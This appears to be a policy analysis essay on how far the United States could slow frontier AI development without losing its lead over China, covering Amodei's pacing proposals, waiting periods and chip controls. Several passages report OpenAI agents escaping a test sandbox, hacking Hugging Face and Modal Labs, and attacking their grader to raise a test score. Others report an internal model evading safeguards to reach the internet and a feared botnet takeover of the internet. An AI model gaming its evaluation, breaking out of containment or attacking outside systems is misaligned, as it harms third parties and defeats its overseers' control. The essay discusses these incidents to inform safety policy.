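Timing is the other difficulty, because both governments would always have a reason to delay negotiations. Washington could wait for a larger lead, and Beijing could wait until it had more chips. If Washington imposes chip controls three days before talks, as it did in November, China may see this as an attempt to gain an advantage, whatever Washington intends.

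The two governments could get around some of these problems by trading access to compute for information about China's chips, in stages. China might declare the chips at one large data centre and admit inspectors. In return, Washington would license Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount of compute for uses other than frontier training. If inspections went well, they could extend the arrangement to more sites. Washington could cut off the rented chips if China cheated. But Beijing would fear losing them in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and would probably insist on buying some chips outright.

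## Can the United States slow down without giving up its lead?

The United States could probably delay its AI development by one to five months and still be ahead of China. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is. That is easily enough time for the two-week wait that Anthropic has adopted, but not for the years of delay that some safety researchers want.

### The lead as a budget

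A country that is ahead can use its lead to slow down. If American companies delay their next model by a month for safety work and China continues at its usual speed, the lead shrinks by a month. A month used in 2027 is no longer available later, when the models may be more dangerous.

Some safety measures mainly cost money. A company that hires more testers has less to spend on chips, but it does not have to stop work while they test. Other measures make the company wait, which directly reduces the lead even if the measures cost little.

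### What safety rules cost

In 2025, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated how far safety laws would set the United States back in that race. Alexander started with compute, of which the United States had about ten times as much as China. He equated this advantage to a lead of one to two years.

Alexander also estimated the cost of complying with safety rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill contained broadly similar rules. The largest companies would have to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a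 company to do the same. Training a model such as GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost.

People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and chips that report their location. The American advantage would then fall slightly:

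10 × 0.98 = 9.8

This loss can be converted into time. If every tenfold increase in compute is worth 12 to 24 months, then:

log₁₀(10 ÷ 9.8) × 12 to 24 months = about three to six days

Alexander contrasted this with chip sales. He cited a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same formula, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months.

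He also thought that some safety rules might increase the American lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their model weights, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. He was more worried about laws that burden the users of AI, such as a 2024 Colorado act that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check their systems for discrimination every year. China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster, so rules that discourage adoption could help China more than rules for a few rich developers would.

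### What has changed since 2025

The compute ratio is still similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. But Chinese models trail by only about five months, so a tenfold compute advantage has given the US a much shorter lead than Alexander assumed. His conclusion about the rules barely changes, because they would still use up less than 1% of the lead.

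AI is also improving faster. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times as fast (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At double the speed, a one-month delay gives up as much progress as a two-month delay did at the old rate.

Alexander's 2% estimate covered tests and paperwork, and he noted that most people who discussed a pause wanted a mutual one. The biggest change since then is in what people are asking for. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company proposed compulsory waiting periods for American developers, which the estimate does not cover.

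### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

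A week later, employees of the leading companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

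The letter had 1,224 signatures after a day, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. According to an early tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was still too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. The vague wording probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, but it also meant that the signatories had not agreed on how much of the American lead to give up, or when.

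### Amodei's September essay

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but by 2026 he considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

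One of Amodei's reasons was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made AI advance "drastically faster" since the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

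He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They would report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, not just the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
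3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The first step takes very little time and makes the others easier to check. The second could slow the whole American industry and so use up its lead. The third would let the United States slow down for longer, because China would be slowing down too.

### The November sequel

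On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal use. Every frontier company would have to allow evaluators inside. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and ban models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

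The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh explains that its safety and security researchers can use a new model during the wait. The company has also postponed pre-training of its next generation of models from November to at least January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It will use the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and it is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security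 work.

OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. It delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time.

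Two groups have estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the waiting periods would delay two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long they would delay superintelligence.

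| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than one waiting period. It is still fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström assumed six more generations before the point of no return and no progress during the waits, which gave a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, but he still considered it far too short.

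Postponing pre-training by six weeks gains even less time. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from one very uncertain model, but they suggest that neither of Amodei's waiting periods would provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

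### Why he wants chip controls but not a pause

Chip controls give the United States more time to slow down without losing its lead, because they make China take longer to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills on chip controls, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Mowshowitz argues that the United States also has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

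If the United States paused, its lead would shrink until it was gone. Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his position depends heavily on the third reason.

Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He favors a conditional withdrawal, in which the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

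One company could also stop on its own. Häggström supports this proposal, which its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and Alexander has argued against it. It would set the United States back much less than a national halt, because the other American companies would keep going. Amodei says that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the leader stopped, the country would lose a few months of its lead at most. The safety benefit would also be small unless the company's example persuaded the others to stop.

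### The reactions

Parekh recounts that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the September plan within hours, but Huang disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. Trump responded with a series of posts about winning the AI race. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised the president's instincts.

How much pacing would help China depends on the length of the wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would set the United States back about five weeks, leaving most of a five-month lead. A 60-day wait would set it back about four months, leaving very little of that lead unless controls also slowed China down. The objection that pacing helps China also assumes that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects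 that Amodei asserts this danger without demonstrating it.

Beijing accused Amodei of Cold War thinking. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to secure a mutual deal by threatening to restrict trade. Amodei can reply that his first two steps do not need Chinese consent, but those steps cannot provide the years that Lifland thinks necessary.

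Others doubt that companies should set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf's newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

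The November essay partly answers this criticism, since it calls for a binding law and Anthropic has accepted some delay. But the company has not adopted the 60-to-90-day delay it wants the law to require. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the voluntary steps to hurt it much.

### The White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence with six American technology companies. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

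If companies honour the accord, outsiders could learn more about what happens inside them, and any later speed limit would require that knowledge. But a voluntary accord sets no enforceable limit on how fast companies improve their models, how much compute they use or how much of their research they hand over to AI. A company that feared falling behind could stop complying without breaking the law. Karpf's objection about penalties applies to the accord at least as strongly as to Amodei's original plan.

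Congress may go further. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

### How many months could the United States spend?

Suppose that the United States wants to keep at least two months of its lead in reserve, and that China maintains its present speed. The delay it can afford is then:

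5-month lead − 2-month reserve = 3 months

The two-month reserve is an assumption, and a more cautious government would choose a larger one. The size of the lead is also uncertain. The margin of error for Kimi K3 allows a gap of three to seven months. A reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* gives a gap of six months for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 23 October with a score of 162 on the ECI. An American model had first exceeded that score on 23 April.

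Unreleased models make this question harder to answer. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got a model of similar strength. If American companies are usually that far ahead of their public models, and Chinese companies are one month ahead of theirs, the true American lead is two and a half months longer than a comparison of public models suggests. Anthropic's pause on general releases could widen the gap between the true lead and the apparent one. Chinese companies might also be holding back more than anyone outside China knows.

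| Assumption | Lead | Affordable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, low end of the range | 3 months | 1 month |
| Kimi K3, central estimate | 5 months | 3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 months | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, high end of the range | 7 months | 5 months |
| Central estimate, adjusted for unreleased models | 7.5 months | 5.5 months |
| China steals the best American model | About 0 | None |

A government that wanted to be fairly sure of staying ahead would plan on a slowdown of about one month. Abu Baker considers a slowdown of that length safe even without China's agreement, provided that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinate. If the whole industry adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would lose slightly more than a month. A 60-day wait would lose four months, which would fit only the more optimistic rows of the table.

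The budget lasts longer if American companies slow down than if they stop. If they worked at half speed while China continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month, so a three-month budget would last six months. If chip controls or better defences against distillation cut China's pace to three quarters, the same budget would last a year and delay American progress by six months. If China also fell to half speed, the lead would not shrink. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, the important question is therefore how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

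### Making the lead last longer

Parrack believes the United States can slow to China's pace and keep its lead because its advantage in compute is much larger than its lead in models. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so this might make the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its compute and use much of the rest for safety and security.

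If this is right, the United States could give up part of its lead and later rebuild it. But its advantage in compute has not so far widened the gap between American and Chinese models. Beijing could also pool its chips in one project, which would be harder for competing American companies to do. The compute advantage is stronger evidence that the United States could recover from a short delay than from a long one.

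Parrack adds that pacing may not set the United States back if it prevents accidents. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. It is unclear how far the argument extends beyond OpenAI, since a setback at one company does not stop its American rivals.

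Security is probably the best use of the time. In July a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). A state could do much more damage, and if it stole a model, American companies would have no lead left to use for safety work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, so there was a lot of work to do. If the six-week postponement of pre-training really delays progress by only a few days, even a slight reduction in the chance of losing the whole lead to theft would justify it.
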